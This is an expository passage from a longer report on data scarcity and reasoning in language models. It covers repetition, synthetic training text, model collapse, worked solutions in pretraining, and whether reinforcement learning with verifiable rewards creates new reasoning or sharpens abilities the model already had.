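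None of this lets a model compute more steps in a row, because the members of an ensemble run side by side and the distilled network is no deeper than its teachers.

Kim and colleagues' study is one of the few to include tests of reasoning. They continued pretraining Llama 3.2 3B on 4 billion tokens of mathematical web text. With standard settings, its score on the GSM8K word problems rose from 28.2% to 38.4%. An ensemble of eight models trained repeatedly on the same text scored 53.0%, compared with 49.5% for a model given standard training on the full 73 billion tokens. On the harder MATH problems, the ensemble and the model trained on the full text both scored about 23%.

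Repeating the text contributed little to the gain on word problems. Smaller batches alone brought the GSM8K score to 44.5%, and adding repetition left it at 44.1%, though repetition did raise the MATH score from 17.6% to 19.7%. The rest of the improvement came from the ensemble. The model trained on the full text had none of these adjustments, so the 17.5-fold reduction in text that Kim and colleagues report is partly due to comparison with an untuned model.

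### Masked text and diffusion models

Another way to prevent memorising is to change the prediction task on every pass. An ordinary model always predicts a given token from the same tokens before it. A masked diffusion model, which is related to the text diffusion models described earlier, learns to fill in tokens hidden at random. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model has new gaps to fill on the same page. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) reports that diffusion models outperform ordinary ("autoregressive") models when training text is limited.

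Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, doubt that the comparison was fair. It used the usual weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds of model, which is far too low for an ordinary model trained on the same text many times. They repeated the comparison with 100 million unique tokens and networks of 257 million parameters.

| Weight decay | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
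|---|---|---|
| Customary | 3.88 | 3.60 |
| Strong | 3.42 | 3.48 |

Most of the gap between the two came from weak regularisation. The second row doesn't prove that ordinary models are better, because a diffusion model's figure is only an upper limit on its true loss. Xu and colleagues also tuned the strong weight decay on ordinary models and used the same value for the diffusion models, which might have done better with their own settings.

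Xu and colleagues then applied the masking to ordinary models. The network trains on both the normal text and a copy with some of the input tokens hidden, and predicts the next token in each. This requires two forward passes per batch but does not change how the finished model generates text. At 1.4 billion parameters, the method lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317, which they estimate is equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text.

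The researchers converted losses into amounts of text with a new scaling law called SoftQ. In the Chinchilla law, halving a given amount of text raises the loss by the same amount for networks of every size. In their runs, a shortage of text raised the loss of large networks more, so in SoftQ the effects of network size and amount of text depend on each other, and whichever is scarcer limits how low the loss can go.

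Reducing memorisation doesn't necessarily lead to more deduction. Xu and colleagues looked at the 0.1% of tokens where masking had helped most and found that 63% of them continued a word or a fragment of one. Many were common words like "and" or "to" in awkward contexts, such as foreign-language text or messy web pages.

### Repeating only the scarce text

Developers can repeat some text more often than the rest. In *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026) mixed small collections, such as German or mathematical text, with plentiful general web text that the model saw only once. Across more than 2,000 runs with networks of 101 to 805 million parameters, the best number of passes over the small collection reached 15 to 20, because the fresh text delays overfitting. This is promising for reasoning, since proofs and worked solutions are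 much scarcer than ordinary web pages.

Repeating high-quality text can still work poorly if the collection is too small. When Sedova and colleagues repeated only the top 1% of web pages by quality, the loss after 30 billion training tokens was 2.80, compared with 2.33 for the top 10%.

The best number of passes for a small model can also be wrong for a larger one. Wang and Kanamori (2026), in *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining*, trained networks on a mixture with 100 million tokens from Proof-Pile-2, a mathematical collection. A network of 50 million parameters did better with 16 passes than with 8. At 520 million parameters, 8 passes gave a loss about half a nat lower than 16 and took half as much training. On legal texts, using the number of passes that suited an 80-million-parameter network raised the 520-million-parameter network's loss by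 about 2.5 nats.

### What repetition could add to the world's text

Epoch AI's estimate implies a stock of roughly 100 trillion unique tokens. If a developer trained a network of 5 trillion parameters on all of them, in line with the rule of 20, the laws' forecasts would differ widely.

By Muennighoff's formula, four passes would be worth 373 trillion fresh tokens, and unlimited passes about 1,640 trillion. With Qin and colleagues' constants, any number of passes would be worth at most about 110 trillion. If Chai and Xiong's penalty is added to Besiroglu and colleagues' revised Chinchilla law, and the network grows with the number of passes to keep 20 training tokens per parameter, a second pass helps slightly, but a third leaves the model worse than a single pass would. This is because the penalty doesn't shrink with scale, while the error left to remove does, and would be only 0.034 nats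 after one pass.

None of the three formulas deserves much trust here, because the imagined network has more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest one used to fit Muennighoff's formula, and thousands of times as many as those used to fit the other two. Qin and colleagues tested their law by fitting it to networks of 14 and 30 million parameters, then predicting the loss of networks up to 20 times as large. The typical error was about 8% of the loss. For the imagined network, an 8% error would be about 0.15 nats, several times what is left to learn.

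Even if the most favourable results carried over and better recipes made text go five times as far, the shortage would arrive less than two years later at the historical rate of growth.

It is also unclear how any of this affects reasoning, because nearly all the experiments measure loss. Qin and colleagues did find that held-out loss predicted performance on other tests equally well for repeated, paraphrased and fresh text. One of those tests was GSM8K, but models that small can hardly solve its problems, so the researchers measured how much probability the model gave to the correct solution. A model can give a correct solution high probability without being able to produce one itself.

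Another objection is that "unique" tokens may not be very unique. Removing duplicate pages doesn't remove texts that make the same point in different words, as with the descriptions of 10,000 churches mentioned earlier. The paraphrasing results give some support to this objection, since larger networks gained less from reworded documents than from repeated ones. The scaling laws already reflect the amount of restatement in the ordinary web text used to fit them. But restatement seems likely to become more common as a collection grows, because the ten-thousandth page on a subject has less chance of containing anything new than the tenth. If so, even a single pass over 100 trillion tokens would include a good deal of repetition.

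## Can new training text be produced?

A developer who runs short of training text can have a language model write more, far faster than people could. Training text that a model has written or rewritten is called *synthetic text*. A model writing from memory can't supply facts it never learned, so the value of its text depends on where new information comes from. The table compares three ways of making synthetic text with the older method of paying people to write.

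| Method | Example | Where new information comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite a document | A rambling web page on bicycle repair becomes a list of questions and answers | The original page |
| Write a textbook from a prompt | A model explains gears to a beginner | The model, and so the text it learned from |
| Keep solutions that pass a check | A model tries a problem 1,000 times and a program keeps the correct attempts | The check |
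| Pay an expert | A mechanic records how she traced a noise to a worn bearing | The expert |

The third method adds the results of a search to the training text. A correct solution already follows from the problem, but finding it can take a long search. If one attempt in 1,000 succeeds, knowing which one provides about 10 bits of information, and a model that trains on that attempt gets the result without repeating the search.

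### How rare cases disappear

*Model collapse* is the gradual decline that occurs when each model trains on the previous model's output. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) attributes it mainly to a progressive loss of information about the real data.

Suppose a collection contains 1,000 proofs. Standard methods account for 900 of them, and each of the other 100 uses a rare trick that appears nowhere else. A model learns these frequencies perfectly and writes 1,000 new proofs, which become the only training text for the next model. Each new proof has a 1 in 1,000 chance of using a given trick, so the chance that none of them uses it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 37%. On average, 63 of the 100 tricks survive, and the others are lost permanently because the next model never sees them. Repeating this process leaves about 27 tricks after five generations and 16 after ten. On average, a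 tenth of the proofs still use rare tricks, so counting those proofs would not reveal the loss.

Sampling at a low temperature, which let the chess models outplay the players they learned from, speeds up the loss of tricks because it favours likely text. If each trick appears half as often in a model's output as in its training text, only about two of the 100 are left after five generations.

Shumailov and colleagues, who introduced the term, reported such a decline in real language models in 2024. They fine-tuned a 125-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, then repeatedly fine-tuned a fresh copy on the previous model's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a tenth of the original text in every round, the models got only slightly worse.

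### Keeping the original text

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) tested whether collapse depends on throwing away the old text. They trained networks of 9 to 125 million parameters on 470 million tokens of simple children's stories. Each network then generated a new collection of the same size, and the next network was trained from scratch.

When the new stories replaced the old ones, the loss on held-out stories rose with each generation. By the tenth, one network was writing "She said goodbye her mom and said goodbye." When the new stories joined all the earlier ones, the loss stayed level or fell. The larger collection doesn't explain the difference, because networks trained on equally large collections of purely synthetic stories still got worse, though more slowly.

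They also proved a version of this for linear regression, a much simpler kind of model. A value of 1 in the table is the squared error that random noise adds when the first model is fitted to the real data.

| Training data for generation i | Error added at generation i | Total after ten generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest model's output, always the same amount | 1 | 10 | None |
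| Only the latest model's output, i times as much | 1/i | 2.9 | None |
| Everything so far, including the real data | 1/i² | At most 1.55 | 1.64 |

In the last row, the newest batch makes up 1/i of the data. Its errors therefore shift the fit 1/i as much, which adds 1/i² to the squared error.

The experiment is reassuring for developers, because they can keep their old web crawls. But it was small, and even its "real" stories were written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) also cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which accumulating too much synthetic data made the final model worse than training on real data alone would have. And keeping the 1,000 original proofs preserves all 100 tricks but adds no new ones.

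### What rewriting gains

Most developers train on synthetic text from an existing model and do not repeat the process over many generations of models. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, training over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They mixed ordinary web pages with either pages that a 7-billion-parameter model had rewritten or textbook chapters it had written from web keywords.

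Training only on rewritten pages was no better than training on the originals, but a mix of one-third rewritten and two-thirds original text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster when the training budget was large. Training only on textbooks was notably worse than training on web pages. A mix with one-third textbooks overtook plain web text after about 20 billion tokens, but raising the share to two-thirds hurt the model's performance. Kang and colleagues see signs of collapse in the results for textbooks but not for rewritten pages.

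They put the best share of rewritten text at about 30%. The figure is rough because their finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. When Llama 3 did the rewriting, the 8-billion-parameter version produced better training text than the 3-billion version, but the 70-billion version did no better, and its Wikipedia-style rewrites were worse.

These results are limited evidence about reasoning for two reasons. The web pages were unfiltered, so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning them up. The loss was also measured on English text without code or mathematics, where few tokens depend on a long deduction.

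*BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, tests larger models on 14 sets of questions, mostly about common sense, reading and school science. The training mixes are 60% ordinary web text and 40% synthetic text. NVIDIA made Nemotron-Synth, one of the alternatives the paper compares, by having a model rewrite high-quality web pages.

| Model | Training tokens | Web text only | With Nemotron-Synth | With BeyondWeb |
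|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 1 trillion | 50.7% | 54.3% | 57.4% |
| 3 billion | 180 billion | 53.5% | 58.8% | 60.8% |
| 8 billion | 180 billion | 56.6% | 61.1% | 63.7% |

The largest BeyondWeb model needed 23 billion tokens to match the performance the web-only model reached after 180 billion. This is hard to reconcile with the forecast by Qin and colleagues that paraphrasing would stop working at 7 billion parameters. But BeyondWeb also started from better pages than its baseline, and DatologyAI sells this kind of data preparation, so the size of the gain needs independent confirmation.

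In a smaller experiment by DatologyAI, a 1-billion-parameter model scored 46.2% after training on 20 billion tokens of web text, and 45.5% after training on half of that text twice. Replacing the second pass with continuations written by Llama 3.1 8B brought the score back to 46.2%, so on these tests the generated text was as good as the missing half. As DatologyAI acknowledges, though, Llama had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens and could add knowledge from that training.

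A frontier developer can't borrow from a stronger model in this way. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) contrasts its results with studies of distillation, where training on purely synthetic text tends to be more efficient. In its own runs of about a trillion tokens, the best synthetic share was only 12.5% for a 3-billion-parameter model and 25% for one of 6 billion. (The second figure was the largest share tried at that size, so the best one could be higher.)

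### What developers put in their corpora

Some developers publish enough to estimate how much of their training data is synthetic. *Nemotron-CC* (2024) describes a dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion, or 30%, are synthetic. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that NVIDIA later produced another 2.1 trillion tokens by rewriting pages of somewhat lower quality with five different prompts. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a mix of 20 trillion tokens for a 400-billion-parameter model, with over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them rewritten web text.

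If 40% of a training corpus is synthetic, the corpus is two-thirds larger than its human text alone. At the historical rate, that covers about seven months of growth. Synthetic text therefore can't postpone the shortage for long unless it makes up most of the corpus, and the experiments with rewriting give little support for using that much.

Developers also use models to rewrite scarce text so that it is more useful for training. Moonshot AI rewrote the factual part of Kimi K2's training text in varied styles, up to twice per document. According to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025), a model rewrote long texts one piece at a time, using the previous rewritten piece as a guide. A DigitalOcean tutorial on Kimi K2 reports that one pass over rephrased text gave better results on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, than ten passes over the original. *Read on Kimi-K2*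 (2025) describes rewriting mathematical text in the style of study notes to strengthen its reasoning.

The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that strict filtering of M.1's training data led to too much repetition of the best text. The developers then accepted a wider range of web pages and used models to rephrase text on a large scale. For code, the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) lists synthetic reviews, tests, explanations and translations between programming languages.

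These methods can fail in ways that are hard to notice in advance. After NVIDIA began training Nemotron 3 Nano, it found that its quality filter had given high scores to translated advertisements and small talk. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that some methods that helped in shorter training runs gave no gain in longer ones. Gains in small experiments, including most of those above, may therefore not carry over to longer runs.

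### Worked solutions during pretraining

To improve reasoning, developers can add problems with every step of the solution written out, including steps that ordinary authors leave out. They usually save this text for post-training. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues, 2025), a study led by NVIDIA, tested the effect of adding it during pretraining.

They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. The training text for one was only web text, mathematics and code. For the other three, 20% of the text was questions with worked answers, taken from a varied collection of 336 billion tokens, from 1.2 million long solutions by strong models, or from both. They then fine-tuned all four models on worked solutions and trained two of them further with reinforcement learning. Each column below uses different tests, so only scores in the same column are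 comparable.

| Worked answers in pretraining | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.7% | 29.9% | 37.9% |
| The long solutions | 55.0% | 37.3% | |
| The varied collection | 64.1% | 46.7% | |
| Both | 64.1% | 51.0% | 56.7% |

(The paper's headline comparison gives the first model 26.6% after fine-tuning. That seems to be an average over several fine-tuning sets, while the other figures in the column are for the long solutions only.)

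Before any post-training, the varied collection raised the average mathematics score from 47% to 76%. The networks were the same size and trained on the same number of tokens, so the first model had been limited by the kind of text it was trained on, rather than by its number of layers or the amount of text. This result is consistent with the argument about weak incentives.

After reinforcement learning, the model trained on both collections solved 45% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 12% for the model trained on neither. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions where guessing gives 25%, the two models scored 32% and 28% respectively.

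Doubling the fine-tuning for the first model raised its score only to 34.0%, below the weakest of the others. Akter and colleagues conclude that a model can't catch up later. But 200 billion tokens, a fifth of a trillion, is probably far more practice than the doubled fine-tuning provided. The first model also seems to have got worse during post-training. Its average on MMLU and a harder version of MMLU fell from 47% to 39%, while the average for the model trained on both collections rose from 54% to 65%. Changes in how the tests were run may explain some of this.

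The study also finds that variety matters more than quality in pretraining, but harm from repetition could explain much of the small collection's poor results. Its 1.2 million solutions would have had to average about 167,000 tokens each to fill 200 billion tokens without repeats, so the model must have seen the same solutions many times.

A more radical approach replaces web text altogether with generated text. *It's All Training* (2026), from the company PleIAs and several universities, describes SYNTH, a dataset of nearly 80 billion tokens built from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. Two helper models trained on a leading model's output turned the articles into questions, lines of reasoning and answers. For arithmetic, a program took about 3,000 problem templates, changed the numbers and recalculated the correct answer to each.

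A 600-million-parameter network trained only on SYNTH, with no post-training, beat two identical networks trained on Wikipedia or educational documents. It led by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests and 11 to 14 on open-ended ones, even though the other two had extra training to learn the answer format.

Most of that lead didn't come from the written reasoning. When the researchers removed it and kept the questions and answers, the multiple-choice score hardly moved, from 42.2% to 41.8%, and the open-ended score fell from 24.3% to 22.0%. Scores on some tests fell further, including a ten-point drop on questions about nuclear engineering. A network this small may be unable to make much use of long reasoning, so the result doesn't contradict the one from NVIDIA.

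### Does such a model still come from pretraining alone?

*It's All Training* notes that developers now add the output of models such as DeepSeek's R1 to pretraining data. R1 learned to write long solutions through reinforcement learning. A new model could learn to do the same by predicting R1's text token by token, without any reinforcement learning of its own.

Judged by its own training, that model is a product of pretraining alone. Another model's reinforcement learning arguably did the hard part, but human text also contains the results of earlier trial and error. A textbook on bridges contains designs that stayed up, which engineers found partly by building bridges that collapsed. If learning from selected successes disqualifies a model, it also disqualifies models pretrained on ordinary human text.

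A model that learns a skill by imitating R1 doesn't show whether larger pretraining would have produced that skill, because R1 already had it. A developer with the world's best model has no stronger model to imitate. It can instead have its current model search for better solutions, keep those that pass a check and pretrain the next model on them. Progress then depends on the search and the check, and pretraining transfers the results to the next model. Such a system may work very well, but it isn't evidence that scaling next-token prediction on human text would have been enough.

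This also makes base models' test scores harder to interpret. The base models that scored 47% and 76% in mathematics were the same size and were trained on the same number of tokens. A high score from a base model released in 2026 might reflect its scale or training on worked solutions from an earlier model.

### Work that nobody has written down

Programs can easily check answers in arithmetic and many programming tasks. Much other work has no answer that a program can verify, and little of it is on the web. Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, thinks most economically important skills hardly appear in existing datasets, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*. He thinks this is why models remain uneven even in well-funded areas such as programming. He expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on collecting data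 on these skills in the coming years.

Recording experts at work solves only part of the problem. Ho points out that a good record shows one path to a result, but not whether the alternatives would have been better or worse. If a laboratory project involves 20 decisions with three options each, there are about 3.5 billion possible paths, and the notebook describes one. A model can easily try other paths in programming, but in a laboratory each one takes materials and perhaps weeks.

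Spending $100 billion could produce a large body of reasoning text, but far less text than the web contains. At $100 an hour, that sum buys a billion hours of expert work. If an expert produces 1,000 useful tokens an hour, the result is a trillion tokens, which is only about 3% of what DeepSeek-V4-Pro trained on but three times as much as NVIDIA's varied collection of worked answers.

Ho has a financial interest because he is starting a business that sells such datasets. His first products cover everyday laboratory work and biological data analysis. He says even GPT-5.6 Sol succeeds at the latter only about 30% of the time. The $100 billion is his forecast, and the article doesn't show how he calculated it.

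Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, bases his view on how unevenly models have improved. He argues that they keep getting better at programming and difficult mathematics because these fields offer clear rewards and complete data, while their simple logic and writing quality stagnate or decline. He is only about 40% confident in this. The earlier finding that GPT-4 could decode a common cipher but not an equally easy rare one is consistent with his argument, though newer models have narrowed that gap.

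How much data the companies will have to buy depends on how well skills transfer between fields. If careful reasoning about software also helps with contracts and chemistry, a modest number of examples from each profession might be enough. The study of influential documents found that models reuse methods across problems of the same type, which is encouraging, but transfer between professions is a much bigger step. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind doubts that language models can come up with a cause that nobody has yet described in words, and suggests giving them simulated worlds where they can run experiments. If he is right, records of past work will not be enough, however many the companies buy.

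## Does reinforcement learning create reasoning or draw out what pretraining learned?

The long worked solutions that developers now add to pretraining text come largely from models trained with reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning only brings out abilities the base model already had, deep reasoning comes mostly from pretraining and is limited by it. If reinforcement learning creates new abilities, developers could get deeper reasoning from a base model that has stopped improving.

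### How the training works

*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as math problems with known answers or coding problems with tests. GRPO, the most common version, repeats three steps.

1. The model writes several attempts at each problem, for example eight.
2. The program gives each attempt 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
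3. The program compares each attempt with the group's average. It then adjusts the parameters so that every token in the better attempts becomes more likely and every token in the worse ones less likely.

If two of the eight attempts are right, the average score is 0.25. Subtracting this average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives each right attempt a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. This happens 99% of the time with a problem the model solves once in 1,000 attempts. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that no method of this family can make progress if the base model never produces a correct answer.

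### Why the answers get longer

Reinforcement learning can make a model's responses longer even when the reward isn't based on length. One forward pass can do only a limited amount of computation, and each extra token adds another pass through all the layers. On hard problems, attempts that take small steps or check a result are therefore right more often, and training makes those habits more common.

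The philosopher Toby Ord reports in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) that DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students, and that a version released in May 2025 used about 23,000. An 80-layer model generating 23,000 tokens runs 1.84 million layers in sequence.

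*Pixel is All You Need* (2026) shows the same effect in a model that reasons by producing a series of images instead of text. On arithmetic expressions, reinforcement learning raised the average number of images from 3.34 to 4.53 in a 33-million-parameter network. Each image covered a smaller part of the calculation and contained fewer errors. Training on worked examples left the average at about 3.3.

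Developers sometimes favour length directly, but a longer answer doesn't necessarily contain deeper reasoning. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a trillion-parameter base model and at first gave longer correct answers more weight. The answers became full of repetition and circular arguments, and their length made training unstable. The team then retrained the base model on the shortest correct answers and removed the extra weight.

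### The pass@k comparison

A model's *pass@k* is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. Pass@1 is the ordinary score, while a large k also counts problems the model solves only occasionally. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. For mathematics, it tested base models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families on six sets of problems, with up to 1,024 attempts per problem.

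The models trained with reinforcement learning scored higher at pass@1. As the number of attempts, k, grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the base model with 32 billion parameters was ahead by about 9% at 128 attempts. Results were similar for programming and visual math problems, though most of the models used for those had already received some post-training before the reinforcement learning.

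The table shows results for a base model with 7 billion parameters over the course of training on Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Both tests use problems that were not in the training set.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, pass@1 | Omni-MATH, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
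| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 450 training steps, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 Omni-MATH problems within 256 attempts than it had before training. On MATH-500, it solved five more problems than before training after 150 steps, but four fewer after 450. Yue and colleagues also tried six training algorithms, and all six finished slightly above the base model on MATH-500 at 256 attempts. The base model therefore often does better when many attempts are allowed, but not always, and in these runs its advantage grew with more training.

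They also checked which problems each model could solve. The base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME problems from 2024. After training it solved 19, all among those 23. In a sample of programming problems, the model it started from had solved 19 of the 20 that the trained model solved. They conclude that current methods make a model find its existing solutions more often but don't give it new ones. Imitating a stronger model did raise the score at every k.

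### How the two curves cross

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives its chance of at least one success in k independent attempts as

$1 - (1-p)^k$

Take 100 problems with these chances of success per attempt:

| Problems | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easier ones | 50% | 90% |
| 10 hard ones | 2% | 20% |
| 30 other hard ones | 2% | 0% |

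The average over all 100 problems is then:

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.8% | 56.0% |
| 10 | 67.3% | 68.9% |
| 14 | 69.9% | 69.6% |
| 100 | 94.7% | 70.0% |

The trained model is much better on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at the 14th attempt because the base model still has a small chance of solving every problem.

Training may remove that chance by changing which strategies a model tends to use on many problems at once. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) suggest this in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, where they describe a model as in effect picking a strategy and then carrying it out. If algebra earns most of the rewards, the model may also start using algebra on a problem that needs a diagram. They compared a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with the same model after training on mathematics, using 16 answers from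 each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66.

A shift in preferences can also raise pass@k when k is large. Suppose training raises a model's chance of solving a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 per attempt. Its chance of solving the problem within 100 attempts rises from 1% to 63%, even though the base model could already find the solution. A higher pass@100 therefore doesn't prove that training created a new method. The score can also fall when training adds new successes on some problems, because losses on others can outweigh them.

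### What a rare success is worth

Some rare successes are luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of the 25 hardest problems it got right, and the trained model to 23 of its 25. On AIME, after they removed the problems that were easy to guess, the figures were five of six for the base model and four of six for the trained one. The samples are small, but luck doesn't explain most of the base model's successes.

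A language model gives almost any text some probability, so with enough attempts it would write any proof. Whether an ability is "in" the base model therefore depends on how many attempts we allow. Yue and colleagues argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts are practical. That is reasonable for a short problem, but a thousand attempts are much less practical for a job that takes a month.

Someone also has to find the right answer among the wrong ones. Nesov points out in *Slowdown After 2028* that outside a test there is often no way to do this. A program can check code or a formal proof, but it can't pick out the one good business plan in 256. Voting doesn't help either when the right answer is rare.

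A method that rarely succeeds is even less useful in long tasks, because the chance of error compounds with each step. Training that only makes existing methods more reliable can therefore make long chains of reasoning practical for the first time.

### Getting similar scores without training

If reinforcement learning mostly makes a model's likely answers likelier, a better way of choosing answers might have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) tested this with *power sampling*, which raises the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and so favours answers that were already likely.

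Power sampling differs from sampling at a low temperature, which favours likely tokens one at a time. Suppose 40% of a model's answers start with symmetry and all continue the same way, while 60% start with algebra and split evenly among three continuations. If we square the probabilities of the first step, algebra gets more weight, 0.36 to 0.16. If we square the probabilities of whole answers, symmetry gets more weight, 0.16 to 0.12, because each algebra answer has a probability of only 0.2. Power sampling therefore avoids likely openings that lead to many unlikely continuations.

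A program can't list every possible answer, so it approximates. It writes 192 tokens, goes back to a random point, rewrites the text from there, and decides which version to keep mainly by how probable the model finds each. It does this ten times before adding the next 192 tokens. These are the single-attempt results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
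| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| After reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling closes 87% of the gap between ordinary sampling and reinforcement learning, and low temperature alone closes 67%. Power sampling also keeps the base model's wide coverage over many attempts. It generates about 8.8 times as many tokens.

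This is strong evidence that much of what a short training run adds was already in the base model. But the run used only the MATH training problems, and it increased the average answer length only from 600 tokens to 671. The experiment doesn't show that sampling could replace training that teaches a model to work through a problem for 20,000 tokens.

Evidence from a smaller model is consistent with this. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 GSM8K problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model got right only after reinforcement learning. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The study also found that longer training can modestly improve reasoning.

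### Signs of something new

Most of the evidence so far comes from school and competition mathematics, which base models have been trained on heavily. The results look different on unfamiliar tasks. Cheng and colleagues tested their mathematics-trained Qwen model on BoxNet, a puzzle that the base model seldom solved. Pass@1 rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and pass@1024 from 34% to 51%.

They also found that 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming problem, all 16 base answers compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the 16 trained answers used a faster binary search. However, 16 answers are too few to show that a strategy is new. If the base model used a strategy in 5% of its answers, there would still be a 44% chance that none of the 16 used it.

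The choice of training problems seems to matter a lot. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Training on problems it already solved fairly often could lower pass@256. The paper also reports that some problems the base model couldn't solve at first became solvable during ordinary training. This result is weaker, because a model with a 1 in 500 chance of solving a problem on each attempt will fail all 256 attempts 60% of the time, and may well solve it in the next 256 without any training.

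ProRL (2025) is the best-known case for running reinforcement learning much longer. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (Zhang, Neubig and Yue, 2025) reports that ProRL improved performance on artificial reasoning tasks where base models had serious limitations. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a possible mechanism, in which training first exploits common solutions and later raises the probability of rare ones that earn high rewards. The later stage would look like the discovery of new solutions at any practical number of attempts, even if the base model could have found them in a million attempts.

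Studies of the networks' internals haven't settled the question. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that training changed which outputs a model produced but not how it represented arithmetic errors internally. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 features that had no measurable link to reasoning early in training but a clear one by the end. It describes them as new, but they might be existing features that training repurposed.

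### An experiment with known training text

Nobody knows exactly what an ordinary base model was trained on, so Zhang and colleagues trained their own from scratch. They generated word problems for which they knew the number of calculations required and could check every step. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, which largely rules out lucky guesses.

Zhang and colleagues pretrained networks of 100 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 calculations, then applied reinforcement learning. On problems of that length, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but never pass@128, much as Yue and colleagues had found. On longer problems, the outcome depended on the training set. Training on problems with 11 to 14 calculations, which the base model solved only sometimes, raised pass@128 on those and on problems with 15 to 20, where the base model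 had almost always failed. The largest gain was 42%. Zhang and colleagues say the training problems have to be at the model's "edge of competence", neither already mastered nor out of reach.

A second experiment tested how much exposure to a setting pretraining had to provide. The pretraining data included problems of every length in one setting, such as a zoo, but only two-calculation problems in another. When the second setting made up at least 1% of the data, reinforcement learning could teach the networks to solve 20-calculation problems in that setting, but it failed when the share was 0.1% or less.

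They also tried *mid-training*, a stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning in which the model continues next-token prediction on text closer to the tasks it will practise later. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the longest problems. Giving reinforcement learning a large share of the compute worked best on those problems, while a small share was enough for problems just beyond the pretraining range.

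In these experiments, the model had to learn the individual calculations from next-token prediction, but reinforcement learning could teach it to chain more of them together. This made its reasoning deeper, even if no single step was new. However, the networks are tiny, and every problem is built from the same few kinds of arithmetic. Real research may need steps that are missing from the pretraining text.

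### Larger models and better base models

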